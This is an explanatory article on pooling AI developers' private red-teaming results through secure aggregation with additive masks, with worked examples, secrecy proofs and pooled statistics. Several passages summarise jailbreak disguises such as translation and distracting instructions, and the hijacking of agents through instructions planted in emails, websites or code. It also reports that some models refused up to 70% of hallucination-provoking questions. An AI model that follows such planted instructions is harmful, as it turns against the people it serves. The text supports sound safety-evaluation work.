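# Secure aggregation with additive masks for pooling AI safety evaluation results

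## Why AI developers might want joint statistics, and what they keep private

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties learn the sum of their private numbers while each party's number stays hidden from everyone else. Computer scientists know it mainly from federated learning, a way of training one AI model on data that never leaves the phones or hospitals that hold it. The arithmetic works for any kind of count, so AI companies could in principle use it to pool the results of their own safety tests, which they guard closely. Each company would enter its private count of failures, and all of them would get back the group's total. Whether this would work and produce a useful figure depends partly on mathematics and partly on how rival companies behave.

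### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

AI developers run safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, before release and usually afterwards too. In one kind, called red-teaming, people or other AI models attack the model by trying to get it to do something it should refuse, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A trick that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

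Suppose that four developers, A, B, C and D, have each red-teamed a model of their own.

| Developer | Successful attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| B | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| C | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| D | 91 | 1,500 | 6.1% |
| All four | 140 | 4,000 | 3.5% |

The bottom row is the joint statistic. Anyone with the other four rows could quickly calculate it, but each developer wants to keep its own row private.

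An attack success rate depends on someone's judgment about what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. OpenAI (2025) ran jailbreak tests on its own models and Anthropic's using 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways, such as by translating it into another language or adding distracting instructions. An automatic grader scored how harmful each answer was. The headline number was an average score on the most harmful tenth of the attempts, not an attack success rate. After reviewing a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the apparent gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader's mistakes. The gap between A's 1.2% and D's 6.1% could likewise reflect different attacks or graders as much as different models, and adding the counts together doesn't correct for those differences.

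Results from one large set of attacks are already public. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the emails, websites or code that an agent reads. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 leading models, though far more often against some than others. Certain attacks worked on many models, and those that worked on the harder models to attack were particularly likely to work on the easier ones too.

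That pattern is a good argument for sharing attacks, since a vulnerability that one developer finds probably exists in other developers' models too. It is a weaker argument for sharing counts, because engineers can't tell from the number 140 which attacks worked or what to patch.

### What the records contain

Each row of the table is based on many records: the attacker's prompts, transcripts of the model's replies, a grader's verdicts, and notes on which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. Developers have different reasons for withholding different parts of these records.

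Developers keep working attacks private because anyone can reuse them until the developer fixes the vulnerability. They also withhold transcripts from weapons tests, which may contain answers that the model should never have given. Test questions are a kind of trade secret, and if they leak into training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Competitors would also learn from an unreleased model's scores what is coming and how close it is to being ready.

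A developer may also want to keep its number private because it is embarrassing or legally risky. A headline could put D's 6.1% next to A's 1.2%, and a lawyer suing D over some later harm would want to know that D had 91 working attacks on file. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of six large AI companies, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

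Developers will apparently share quite sensitive material with a tester who doesn't sell a competing product. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and test models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its models at different stages of development. But developers resist sharing such material with each other and with the public, the two audiences a joint figure would serve.

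### What a joint figure would add

The most obvious benefit is an industry-wide rate. A regulator or insurer could track the 3.5% figure each quarter to see whether models are getting harder to break, without asking any developer to disclose its own results.

Each developer could also compare its own rate with the joint rate. A learns that its 1.2% is well below the joint rate, and D learns that it has a problem. But the comparison is crude. B's 3.0% is also below the joint rate, which might reassure B, even though A and C both did better. B is below the joint rate only because D supplies 91 of the 140 successes. Without D, the joint rate would be 49 in 2,500, or just under 2%.

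Pooling helps most, statistically, with rare failures. Even if none of the four developers has seen a particular serious failure, its true rate may not be zero. If the true rate per attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper bound. A, with 1,000 attempts, can rule out rates above about 0.3%, and C, with 500, can rule out rates above about 0.6%. By pooling their 4,000 attempts, the four developers can rule out rates above about 0.075%.

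But this bound applies to the average rate across the four models, weighted by the number of attempts on each, so it does not show that A's model is any safer than A already knew. If the other three models had no risk, a rate of 0.3% in A's model would still be just about compatible with 4,000 clean attempts. The tighter bound is therefore useful for judging the industry as a whole, but a developer learns little from it about its own product unless there is reason to think that the models share weaknesses, as the hijacking competition suggests they sometimes do.

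### How developers share results now

Competing AI developers share safety and security information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Over the following year, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the firms exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks, under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum now wants to bring in other leading AI companies.

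Rival developers do share working attacks with each other. However, they share them as individual items, and none of these documents mentions computing a statistic from the members' private results.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the assessments as simultaneous. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public interface, after both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. The Claude models were about as good as OpenAI's best at keeping a secret password from a persistent user, but did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. They refused to answer up to 70% of the time on questions designed to provoke invented facts.

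This was close to the opposite of secure aggregation, since every result was published with a company's name on it. The models were already on sale, which made the exercise easier, because anyone with an account could have attacked them. OpenAI said it was not claiming an exact comparison, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. It added that more standardisation would make future rounds easier. A pool would need common standards even more, since nobody could check the inputs afterwards and notice that two developers had counted differently.

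Outside researchers who find jailbreaks have a harder time reporting them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many developers offer no way to report a jailbreak, most existing channels require broad non-disclosure agreements, and developers grade the submissions themselves using opaque criteria.

More structures for cooperation between AI developers may be coming. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July agenda that draws on interviews with people in industry and government, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities. It observes that a failure discovered at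 one organisation often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. One project the agenda proposes is privacy-preserving incident sharing, with aggregation as a possible method, but it names no system that does this.

### The nearest thing in use

Two searches in late 2026, one of research preprints and one of the wider web, found no case of secure aggregation being used on AI safety evaluations. Two searches are thin evidence, and companies might use the technique without announcing it, but if a public example exists, it is not prominent.

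The closest existing work is a pilot by Trask and colleagues, which used a secure enclave instead of additive masks. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it runs and that hides the data from the machine's operator. They placed a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and part of a private safety benchmark, AILuminate, inside the enclave. The model's owner and the benchmark's owner each check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software before sending anything in. The test runs inside, and only aggregate metrics come out. The privacy depends on hardware, so the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could break it if they worked together.

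In an earlier trial, Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, tested the same idea using the old model GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions as public stand-ins. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a running time of under two hours. Both projects hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the model's owner, but neither combines results from rival developers.

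### Federated learning, the roles and the adversaries

Secure aggregation is best known for solving a similar problem in federated learning. There, a server sends the current version of a model to many devices or organisations. Each one trains the model a little on its own data and sends back an update, a long list of numbers describing how the model should change. The server applies the average of the updates to the model and repeats the process. The raw data stays with the participants, but an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation gives it the sum and hides the individual updates. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a design for markets in private data, states the guarantee that individual responses are never revealed and that the total is revealed only if enough participants take part.

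The same protocols apply if developers replace the phones and counts of successful attacks replace the model updates. However, federated learning may involve thousands of phones, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members.

In such a pool, the developers hold the private numbers. A coordinator, which technical papers usually call the server or the aggregator, adds up what the developers send. In the simplest protocols, each developer first adds a random number, called an additive mask, to its count, and the masks cancel in the sum. A trusted dealer is a party that generates these masks, and everyone else assumes that it does so correctly and keeps them secret.

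Cryptographers classify potential adversaries by how they might behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives. Such a coordinator would report 140 correctly and keep a copy of every message in case it revealed something. A malicious party may also break the rules, for instance by sending false values or dropping out when it suits them. Parties of either kind may collude, meaning that two or more combine what they know to uncover someone else's number. When the parties are companies competing for the same customers, a designer should assume they are at least honest-but-curious.

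### Five premises

The case for pooling safety results in this way needs five things to be true at once.

1. **The useful statistics are sums.** The 3.5% qualifies, since it takes two sums (140 and 4,000) and a division. OpenAI's average over the most harmful tenth of attempts is harder, because finding the worst tenth across all four developers means comparing their records.
2. **The masks hide the inputs.** A coordinator that receives D's masked count should know no more about the 91 than it did before.
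3. **The developers can find a dealer they all trust, or can do without one.** A dealer that leaks D's mask to the coordinator has leaked the 91.
4. **The total gives nobody away.** With thousands of phones this is easy to believe. With four companies, each of which already knows its own contribution to the 140, it needs an argument.
5. **The numbers are true.** If D enters 9 instead of 91, the total falls to 58 and the joint rate to 1.45%, and the protocol that hides D's number hides the lie along with it. Checking is hard enough without any cryptography: as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has pointed out, independent researchers have no way to validate what developers say about their internal red-teaming.

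## How additive masks hide each number and reveal the total

Only the second of the five premises, that the masks hide the inputs, can be fully proved mathematically. The proof is a few lines long and uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around.

### Arithmetic with a modulus

On a clock, four hours after ten is two, because the numbering starts again after 12. Modular arithmetic wraps around in the same way, at a number the users choose, called the modulus. With a modulus of 10,000, the only numbers are 0 to 9,999, and 9,999 + 1 is 0. The sum of two numbers is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by 10,000, which is the last four digits, so 7,000 + 4,500 is 1,500. Subtraction wraps the other way, so 3 − 5 is 9,998. Mathematicians write "mod 10,000" after a sum to show that it wraps at 10,000.

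Wrapping after every addition gives the same result as wrapping once at the end, so the coordinator can add numbers that have already wrapped and still get the right total.

### The protocol, step by step

Alexandru and Pappas (2020), in *Private Weighted Sum Aggregation*, describe a protocol they call the most intuitive way to compute a private sum. Here is how it works with the four developers and a trusted dealer who supplies the masks.

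1. The dealer draws three masks at random, with every number from 0 to 9,999 equally likely. Suppose it gets 4821, 7390 and 1156, which sum to 13,367. It sets the fourth mask to 6633, which brings the sum to 20,000, or 0 mod 10,000. It then sends each developer one mask, privately.
2. Each developer adds its mask to its count, mod 10,000, and sends the result to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator adds the four masked counts, mod 10,000.

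| Developer | Count | Mask | Masked count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4821 | 4833 |
| B | 30 | 7390 | 7420 |
| C | 7 | 1156 | 1163 |
| D | 91 | 6633 | 6724 |
| Ordinary sum | 140 | 20,000 | 20,140 |
| Sum mod 10,000 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The coordinator sees only the last column. None of those four numbers wrapped, but they could have. If D's mask had been 9,950, D would have sent 41, which is less than its true count.

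Each developer sends one short message, which is the least communication possible if nothing beyond the sum may leak. *Private Sum Computation* (Chou, Kliewer and Yener, 2026) proves that, under this condition, every participant must send at least as many bits as its input contains. It also proves that a group of *n* participants needs at least *n* − 1 inputs' worth of randomness in total. The dealer meets this minimum by making three free draws for four developers.

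Anyone who sees all four masked counts can add them up to get the total. In *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have every participant send its masked number to all the others, so that each can work out the total without a coordinator. Alexandru and Pappas instead give the coordinator a fifth mask, so that only the coordinator can read the result. For a joint rate the developers mean to publish, the version without the fifth mask looks better, because each developer can check that the coordinator got 140.

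All four developers have to send their messages. If D's never arrives, the other three add up to 3,416, which is useless, and the group has to start again with new masks. That would be a serious flaw with phones, which often lose their connection. Hartebrodt and Röttger (2022), in *Privacy of federated QR decomposition using additive secure multiparty computation*, consider a closely related scheme to be suitable for relatively few participants that don't drop out at random. Four companies reporting once a quarter should fit that description.

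### Why the masked counts give nothing away

D's message alone, 6724, gives the coordinator no evidence for any count over any other. For every possible count, exactly one mask would have produced 6724. The mask was 6633 if the count was 91, 6715 if it was 9, and 5224 if it was 1,500. Each mask had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, so the coordinator was equally likely to see 6724 whatever D's count was.

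(D's mask was the one that the dealer calculated instead of drawing, but this doesn't matter. It depends on three random draws, so it is just as evenly spread as they are, and any three of the four masks are independent of each other.)

This is a version of the one-time pad, a cipher more than a century old. Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a textbook chapter, gives the same proof for addition with any modulus. More computing power doesn't help an attacker, because a coordinator that tried all 10,000 masks on D's message would get every number from 0 to 9,999 exactly once, with no way to tell which is right. Cryptographers call this property perfect secrecy, and *Perfect Secrecy* (Cash, 2021) traces the definition to Claude Shannon. If the coordinator already had good reason to think that D's count was between 50 and 150, it still has that reason after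 seeing 6724.

But the coordinator has four messages, and their masks are linked because they sum to zero, so the argument needs a second step. Suppose the true counts had been 35 each, which also makes 140. Subtracting 35 from each message gives masks of 4798, 7385, 1128 and 6689. These add up to 20,000, so the dealer could have drawn them.

The same is true of any counts that total 140. If *y* is a message, *x* a count and *r* a mask, each candidate set of counts fits the four messages with exactly one set of masks, given by *r* = *y* − *x*. Those masks sum to 140 − 140 = 0, as the rules require. The dealer chooses among 10,000³ (a trillion) sets of masks with equal probability. The four messages therefore had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing if the counts were 12, 30, 7 and 91, and the same chance if they were 35 each, or if A had all 140 and the others had none. The coordinator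 can rule out only sets of counts with a different total.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) states in a lemma that the masked values look uniformly random apart from their sum. In the paper's protocol, which Google researchers designed for phones, pairs of participants generate the masks instead of a dealer, but the messages have the same distribution as they would with a dealer.

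The wrapping is essential because with ordinary addition and masks from 0 to 9,999, a message of 10,050 would show that the count was at least 51, and a message of 5 would show that it was at most 5. The masks also have to cover the whole range. If the dealer drew masks only from 0 to 99, a message of 150 would show that the count was between 51 and 150.

Some papers in this field assume that the inputs are random and independent. Attack counts meet neither condition, because most are small and one good jailbreak can raise several at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues need the assumption only to prove that their scheme is as efficient as possible. The secrecy holds for any inputs, and the argument above requires no assumptions about them either.

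### What the protocol guarantees

The formal guarantee uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For a coordinator working alone, it is

I(counts; messages | total) = 0.

Once you know the total, you learn nothing more about the counts from the messages. Chou and colleagues also account for collusion by adding the colluders' counts and masks to what the coordinator knows. If A gives the coordinator its count of 12 and its mask of 4821, they can work out that the counts of B, C and D add up to 128, but not what each count is. If A, B and C all collude, they can find D's count by subtracting their own from the total, and no protocol that reveals the total could prevent that.

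The guarantee depends on the masks being evenly random, secret and fresh, and on everyone following the rules. *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* (Sun, 2026), one of the newest theoretical treatments, still assumes that no party deviates from the protocol, even by dropping out. Cash warns his students that a real attack may succeed without contradicting the proof, for instance if someone steals the laptop that holds the key. Here the key is D's mask, 6633. Anyone who gets it from D's computers or the dealer's can subtract it from 6724 to recover D's number.

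The masks do not protect the total from false inputs either. If D falsely reported 9, it would send 6642, which looks no more suspicious than 6724. An outsider who intercepts D's message and subtracts 80 from it lowers the joint total to 60 without learning D's count. Digital signatures would stop the outsider, but D could sign its own false number. The proof also does not show that the total itself is safe to reveal.

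### Why independent noise is not enough

Each developer could instead add random noise to its own count, which is simpler because it needs no dealer, but the noise doesn't cancel in the total.

Suppose each developer adds a random whole number between −50 and 50. The typical error (standard deviation) is about 29 for one developer and about 58 for the sum of four, which would make the noisy total nearly useless if the true total were 140. The noise wouldn't hide the inputs very well either. If D reports a blurred count of 120, its true count must be between 70 and 170. A wider range of noise would hide the inputs better but make the total less accurate.

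The usual form of this idea is local differential privacy, in which participants add noise calibrated to limit what anyone can infer about them. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) reports that the error in a sum over *M* participants generally grows with the square root of *M*. According to *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), masking gives perfect secrecy and usually an exact result, while noise leaks a little information and makes the result less accurate.

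Additive masks hide each number and reveal the total because they are coordinated so that each looks like pure noise on its own, but all of them cancel in the sum. *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (2026) describes a middle way between masks and independent noise. It coordinates the participants' noise so that much less of it remains in the sum, and matches the accuracy of a trusted server that adds noise only once.

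An advantage of noise is that whatever remains in the total also protects the total, whereas masks cancel out and reveal the exact total. Participants can combine the two methods by each adding a small share of noise to their count before masking it.

### Turning results into numbers the protocol can add

The modulus must exceed the largest possible total, not just the largest count. All four counts in the example are below 100, but with a modulus of 100 the total would come out as 40, and the joint rate as 1% instead of 3.5%. Nothing in the output would reveal the error. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) points out that individual inputs can wrap without affecting the result, provided the true sum stays within range.

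*Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for the size of the modulus. With *N* participants, log₂ *N* extra binary digits, rounded up, are always enough. Four developers need two more digits than the largest count takes up, and six need three. The same experiments found no strong link between this safety margin and the accuracy of the trained model, so a model with many parameters can apparently absorb some wrapped sums. A pool that publishes a single figure can't absorb them, but it sends so little data that it can use a 64-bit modulus, which is over 18 quintillion, without worrying about overflow.

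Developers must convert fractions to whole numbers, because the secrecy proof holds only for whole numbers in a fixed range. Suppose an automatic grader scores the harmfulness of each answer, and D's scores add up to 37.254. If the developers agree to multiply everything by 100 and round, D enters 3,725, and the coordinator divides the final total by 100. The rounding error is at most 0.005 per developer, or 0.02 for all four. However, scaling lowers the largest total that a given modulus can represent. With a modulus of 10,000, a joint score of 100 would become 10,000 and wrap to 0. Software often scales by a power of two instead, as in *A Scalable Approach for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning* (2020).

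Some numbers could be negative if developers reported changes since the previous quarter. The upper half of the range usually represents negative numbers. A developer whose count fell by 3 enters 9,997, and the coordinator reads any total above 5,000 as negative, so 9,860 means −140. The true total must then lie between minus half and plus half of the modulus, according to *NFSA* (2026), a recent protocol that uses this convention.

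Developers will usually want to submit several numbers at once. The joint rate already needs two, successes and attempts. They can send a list, with a separate set of masks for each position. For the attempts, suppose the dealer draws 2750, 9064, 318 and 7868, which again sum to 20,000. A sends 3750, B sends 64 (10,064 mod 10,000), C sends 818 and D sends 9368. These add up to 14,000, which is 4,000 mod 10,000. The list could also cover different kinds of attack, though each added entry reveals another total.

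### Never use a mask twice

Suppose D reuses its mask of 6633 the next quarter, when it has 118 successful attacks, and sends 6751. When the coordinator subtracts the 6724 that D sent last quarter, the mask cancels out, leaving 27, the increase in D's count. If D's count for either quarter ever becomes public, the coordinator can also recover the mask and work out the other count.

Using the same mask for two entries in a list causes a similar leak. If D masks both its successes and its attempts with 6633, it sends 6724 and 8133. The difference is 1,409, the number of attacks that failed. Anyone who knows that D made 1,500 attempts can then work out that 91 succeeded.

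It is tempting to reuse masks because distributing new ones every round costs money and effort in a large system. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) argues that a published protocol, MicroSecAgg, sets up each user's mask once and keeps it for every round, so an attacker with two of a user's masked updates could subtract one from the other to cancel the mask. The attack may be harder than the paper suggests. By the paper's own description, users send a number raised to the power of the masked update, and that number changes each round, so the attacker would first have to recover the exponent. The protection then comes from the difficulty of that step rather than from the mask.

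One accepted way to avoid constantly redistributing masks is for participants to keep one long-lived secret and use it to calculate a fresh mask from each round number. The function they use produces outputs that look random to anyone without the secret. Alexandru and Pappas describe another method, which puts the masks in an exponent and needs only one set of them. With either method, secrecy is no longer perfect because it depends on certain calculations being too hard for an attacker.

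A small pool of AI developers has little need for any of this. A developer that reports two numbers every quarter needs eight masks a year, so a dealer could give each developer enough for ten years in a single list of 80 numbers. But anyone with the dealer's copy of those lists could unmask every report for the decade. *Federated Dynamic GNN with Secure Aggregation* (2020) notes that a dealer that trustworthy is hard to find in practice.

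## Which risk statistics can be computed from totals

Secure aggregation gives developers only sums, but it works for any statistic in which addition is the only step that combines different developers' numbers. Each developer can do any calculation on its own records before masking the result, and anyone can do any calculation on the totals afterwards.

Statisticians worked out much of what can be computed from totals two decades ago, with drug companies and government agencies in mind. *Secure, Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Distributed Databases* (Karr, Fulp and colleagues, 2005) shows how the owners of several private databases can get the answer they would get by merging them, without doing so. Each owner computes sufficient statistics, which are summaries that contain everything its data can contribute to a particular estimate. The group then adds up the summaries with a protocol that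 hides who contributed what. For example, to find an average income, the owners privately sum their total incomes, then their numbers of records, and divide the first sum by the second. They can compute a joint attack success rate the same way, with successes in place of income and attempts in place of records.

### Averages, spreads and counts

Several other statistics for the four developers reduce to sums in the same way.

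| Statistic | What each developer enters | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | Successes; attempts | 140; 4,000 | 3.5% |
| Average of the four rates | Its rate, in % | 11.67 | 2.9% |
| Standard deviation of the four rates | Its rate; its rate squared | 11.67; 49.20 | 1.9 percentage points |
| Developers above 5% | 1 if its rate is above 5%, otherwise 0 | 1 | One of four |
| Histogram of rates (0–2%, 2–4%, 4–6%, over 6%) | 1 in its own bin, 0 in the others | 2; 1; 0; 1 | Two low rates, one middling, one high |

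The standard deviation measures how far the rates typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average of the squared rates minus the square of the average rate, which here is 49.20/4 − (11.67/4)² = 3.79.

The joint rate is higher than the average of the four rates because it gives most weight to D, which ran the most attempts. Neither figure is weighted by how many people use each model. To compute a rate that is, each developer could enter its number of users and its rate multiplied by that number. If A, B, C and D had 500, 300, 150 and 50 million users, the result would be about 2.0%. All three averages are defensible, so the developers would have to agree on one in advance.

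The number of developers with rates above 5% can be computed from totals because each developer compares its own rate with a public threshold, so nobody has to compare two private numbers.

Histograms can also describe individual test results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a testing tool in which an AI judge grades each test conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool converts the average grade to a score out of 100. It also reports the share of conversations graded 0, because a high average can hide severe failures. For example, a model with 95 fours and five zeros in 100 conversations scores 95, the same as a model with 80 fours and 20 threes. A pool could compute both the score and the share of zeros from five totals, the number of conversations at each grade.

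A finer histogram can also approximate OpenAI's average over the most harmful tenth of attempts, which sums can't give exactly. Suppose a grader scores the answers from 4,000 attempts for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the totals are 140 answers above 0.9, 100 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 200 between 0.7 and 0.8. The worst tenth is then the 140, the 100 and the worst 160 of the 200. Their average must lie between about 0.80 and 0.90, and narrower bins would tighten that range.

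### Regression

Developers might also want to know what makes attacks succeed. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, needs only sums of products. Suppose that each attempt is a conversation with *x* turns, and that *y* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. With *N* attempts in all, the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = (*N*·Σ*xy* − Σ*x*·Σ*y*) / (*N*·Σ*x*² − (Σ*x*)²),

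where each Σ is a total over every developer's attempts. If the 4,000 attempts have 12,000 turns between them, the squared turns add up to 60,000, and the 140 successful attacks took 840 turns, the slope is 0.0175. Each extra turn goes with a success rate 1.75 percentage points higher.

With more variables, the sums of products fill a table, and the participants add up their tables entry by entry. Karr and colleagues tried this on 1,318 chemical compounds, using 90 chemical features to predict how well each compound dissolves in water. They divided the compounds among four imaginary companies, one of which got only 16, too few for it to run the regression alone. Those 16 compounds still changed the joint result slightly, so the larger companies gained something by including that company. But the table for this regression has 4,278 distinct entries, and every extra total that a pool publishes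 reveals a little more about the inputs.

A regression on pooled data can mislead if the developers differ. If D's testers hold the longest conversations, and D's model is the weakest for some unrelated reason, long conversations will look more dangerous than they are. To avoid this, each developer can subtract its own average *x* from every *x* and its own average *y* from every *y* before multiplying them. The slope is then the total of the products divided by the total of the squared adjusted *x* values. This requires two totals instead of five, and it compares only attempts on the same developer's model.

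### Testing whether the rates differ

The joint rate of 3.5% doesn't show that D's rate is 6.1% while A's is 1.2%. One more total can show that the rates differ without showing whose is high. Each developer squares its number of successes and divides by its number of attempts, which gives 0.144 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.098 for C and about 5.5207 for D. To submit whole numbers, the developers multiply these values by 10,000 and round, and they use a larger modulus than before. The total is 66,627, which the coordinator divides by 10,000 to get 6.6627.

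A chi-square test measures how far a set of counts is from what a single shared rate would produce. If every model had the same rate *p*, a developer with *n* attempts would expect *np* successes. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual successes *x* and the expected ones, each scaled by the variation that chance alone would cause:

χ² = Σ (*x* − *np*)² / (*np*(1 − *p*)).

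With *p* set to the joint rate, multiplying out the square leaves nothing but totals:

χ² = (6.6627 − 140²/4,000) / (0.035 × 0.965) = 1.7627 / 0.033775 ≈ 52.

The test has 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of developers. If the true rates were equal, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, and would reach 52 about three times in 100 billion. So the rates differ. But A and D could swap all their records without changing any of the three totals, so an outsider can't tell from the totals which developer has the high rate. D will have a good idea, since it knows its own rate.

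The test also assumes that attempts are independent, which red-teaming attempts often aren't. For instance, the many disguises that OpenAI gave each forbidden question may well succeed or fail together. If the four developers' attempts came in batches of ten with identical outcomes, they would provide only a tenth as much evidence as they seem to, and the statistic would fall to 5.2, which could easily arise by chance. Counting questions instead of attempts would help, but the developers would have to decide to do so beforehand, because the problem can't be detected from the totals.

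### Failures that nobody has seen

Pooling also lowers the upper bound on the rate of failures too rare for any one developer to observe. If each of the four developers makes 500 attempts to produce some catastrophic behaviour and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound falls from about 0.6% for one developer to about 0.15% for all four.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises earlier work on attack success rates for not identifying which gaps in the evidence more data would close. Other developers' data closes the gap for A's model only if all four models have the same underlying failure rate. Otherwise the 0.15% describes the average of the four, and a single model could still fail 0.6% of the time.

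The chi-square test can't check whether the rate is shared when there are no successes, because the joint rate is then zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The developers would need some other reason to believe in a shared rate. In the hijacking competition that CAISI reported on, attacks worked far more often on some models than on others, which suggests that rates differ.

Batches distort this bound even more than they distort the chi-square test. If one developer's 500 attempts are 25 questions, each asked in 20 forms that succeed or fail together, the developer has only 25 independent trials, and its bound is about 11% instead of 0.6%.

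### What sums cannot show

An attacker can choose which model to attack, and will probably choose the weakest, so the figure that matters most to the public may be the highest of the four rates. Addition can't produce that figure, although the histogram in the table shows that it is above 6%. Addition also can't produce the median, which is 2.2%, halfway between C's rate and B's. Publishing enough totals would eventually give both figures, but only by revealing all four rates. The sums of the rates, their squares, their cubes and their fourth powers are together enough to work out all four, though not which developer has which.

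Oh and Bui (2026) raise a similar worry about averages in federated learning. In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, they argue that one participant's version of a model can gradually lose its safety training while the average conceals the damage, since the server never sees that participant's outputs. They reason from how such systems work and don't measure how often this happens. An average over a pool of developers can hide one developer's result by the same arithmetic, and D's 6.1% is a small example.

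Developers would need secure comparison to find a maximum or a median without revealing the other numbers. This technique determines which of two private numbers is larger without revealing either. Like secure aggregation, it belongs to a broader family of methods called secure multi-party computation. Cordova Niewold's bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), applied these methods to invented security data from simulated organisations. The program computed an average exposure score, the number of organisations above a threshold, a group alert and the highest score. Secure aggregation could handle the average and the number above the threshold, but the highest score needs secure comparison, as does the alert if the number behind it is to stay hidden.

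Cordova Niewold reports that the heavier tools ran in under 0.11 seconds for up to ten organisations, rising to almost six seconds and 475 megabytes of communication for 50. Computing requirements therefore shouldn't stop a pool of four or six developers from finding their highest rate, though D's reluctance to have it published might.

You can't tell from totals whether the same jailbreak works on several models, because A's 12 successful attacks and D's 91 could have ten prompts in common or none. You have to compare the lists of prompts. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Karr and colleagues sketch a simple version in which each item is a number. One party constructs a polynomial that equals zero only at the numbers on its own list and sends it to the other party, who evaluates it at each of their numbers.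 A result of zero means a match. They concede that the sketch isn't realistic for short identity numbers, because the recipient could try every possible number. Standard algorithms can also find a polynomial's zeros directly, so practical protocols of this type encrypt the coefficients.

Exact matching fails if two developers' jailbreak prompts differ by one word, so the developers would need a shared catalogue of attacks, with a label for each. Each developer enters 1 for every catalogued attack that worked on its model and 0 for the rest, and the total for each attack is the number of models it broke. This is probably the most useful total for engineers, since an attack that breaks all four models deserves attention before one that breaks a single model.

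Secure aggregation only works for attacks that are already in the catalogue. To warn other developers about a new one, a developer has to send them the attack itself, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do.

### Whether the results are comparable

Karr and colleagues point out that database owners must first make sure that their records don't overlap and that they all use the same variables in the same units. Agreeing on what counts as a "successful attack" is much harder for companies than agreeing to report incomes in dollars.

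Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often can't support the comparisons people make with them. They discuss comparing rates, but adding counts has the same problem, because the total of 140 has no clear meaning if A's 12 and D's 91 count different things.

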